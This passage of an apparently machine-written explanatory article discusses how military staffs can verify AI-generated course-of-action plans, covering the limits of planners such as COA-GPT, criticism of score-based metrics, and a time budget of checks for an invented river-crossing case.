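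The search took an average of 456 seconds for ten platoons on twelve processor cores. In the test scenario, the defenders needed seven platoons to stop the enemy. The planner sorted the placements of those seven into 51 groups, and only two groups contained any winning placements, so a commander can see how little room for error there is.

The planner is easy to check, but it ignores terrain and weather, moves all friendly units at 30 km/h, and keeps the enemy platoons on fixed routes regardless of what the defenders do. A real enemy would probably go round a strong position. Schubert and colleagues state these limits, so a staff can judge whether they matter. The limits would rule out the planner in its present form for a river crossing, which depends heavily on the ground and the water level.

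*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes CADET, an older planning tool for US Army ground operations that left the idea for a COA, and the reasons for it, to an officer. The officer entered the idea as a sketch and a short statement, and the software worked out the tasks, timings, supplies and likely losses in a matrix that the staff could read line by line.

Repeatable results make checking easier too. A planner called LG RAID uses a decision tree instead of a language model. An executive at a company that builds it into training simulations told Army Technology that such software "has to do the same thing every time if no variables have changed". With a planner like that, staff can make one edit and see its effect in a single rerun.

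Explicit rules make a system less flexible. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) regard rule-based systems as easier to interpret than those that learn everything from data, but think rule-based wargame simulations struggle with the number of variables on a modern battlefield. They propose combining rules with learning from data.

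### When numbers crowd out judgement

Most of these checks produce numbers, and Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, thinks planners trust numbers too readily. His main historical example is the body count in Vietnam, which American leaders used to measure progress. Units inflated their figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would not have measured the enemy's determination. He cites a later study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

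Gallitelli sees the same danger in COA-GPT. A plan that destroys the most enemy units may score best even if a manoeuvre around them would achieve the mission with less fighting. The scores leave out civilians' attitudes, the enemy's will and the long-term consequences. The scoring also treats every unit's location as known and every action's effect as clear, which leaves no room for what Clausewitz called friction, the countless small things that go wrong in war. Gallitelli fears that the scores will give commanders an illusion of objectivity and control, and that they will neglect whatever the software cannot count.

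The brigade's matrix is open to the same criticism. Its four criteria leave out what happens to the village beside the ford and whether a battalion that lost a company last week can face another night attack. The totals of 12 and 13 come from a few people's opinions about ranks and weights, even though they look like measurements.

Gallitelli calls metrics indispensable for working out what forces a task needs, but objects to using them to predict who will win. The river example fits this distinction. Dividing 60 km by 20 km/h exposed an error that an experienced officer might have missed at hour 20, and the travel time does not depend on a commander's intuition. Adding the ranks, however, mostly hid a choice between time and lives. Gallitelli also suggests that future software should give ranges and levels of confidence instead of single scores. This would help, though a range can have as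 little basis as a single figure.

### What to check when time is short

Checking the model's answers takes time that the AI was supposed to save. The Swedish Defence Research Agency tested a language model adapted for tactical planning with 71 participants in two studies. Many felt that verifying its answers took too long, and several found it inadequate with maps, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

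Suppose the brigade receives its orders 24 hours before the tanks must move. Under the one-third rule, the headquarters has eight hours to plan. The Army guide's rule of thumb gives 30 to 35 per cent of that time to wargaming, comparison and approval together, or about two and a half hours. The times below are rough estimates for this invented case, in the order the staff would do the work.

| Check | Time | If time is short |
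|---|---|---|
| Keep casual preferences out of the prompt | 5 minutes | Keep |
| Sketch a human COA before reading the model's | 45 minutes | Have each section write down its own key figures instead |
| Trace the critical facts and recompute the timings | 30 minutes, with sections working in parallel | Keep |
| Wargame a COA against one enemy COA | 60 to 90 minutes | Play only the crossing itself |
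| Recalculate the matrix with other weights | 10 minutes | Brief the raw figures instead |
| Test the stated reason and the email's effect | 30 minutes for one officer | Drop |
| Set up and run a simulation | An hour or more | Drop first |

A staff loses little by dropping the reruns if it presents B on reasons it has checked for itself. The reruns matter if the staff wants to tell the commander why the model chose B, or to offer the model's choice as evidence. The facts and timings come near the top because an error in them can ruin any COA.

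A staff also has less to check when it develops fewer COAs. The guide's fastest method, recommended only when time is severely limited, is to develop a single COA, with branches, against the enemy's most likely COA. The commander wargames it mentally before the staff refines it. Asking a model for ten COAs would add to the checking, because each would need its own march table and wargame. The staff may be tempted to do so anyway, since the model can write them with almost no effort.

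### What no check reaches

No check can establish what the enemy commander will do if he has not yet decided, or whether 90 minutes is worth losing two crews. The staff may also miss an assumption that it shares with the model. If both wrongly assume that this enemy does not fight at night, the officers' own COA will contain the same mistake, and the wargame may too.

Even a plan that passes every test will meet events nobody foresaw. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to division planning, measures a plan by "whether the plan facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events". For COA B, a staff might ask what the brigade would do if the ford became impassable at 02:00, with 40 tanks on the far bank, 50 on the near one, and three hours of darkness left.
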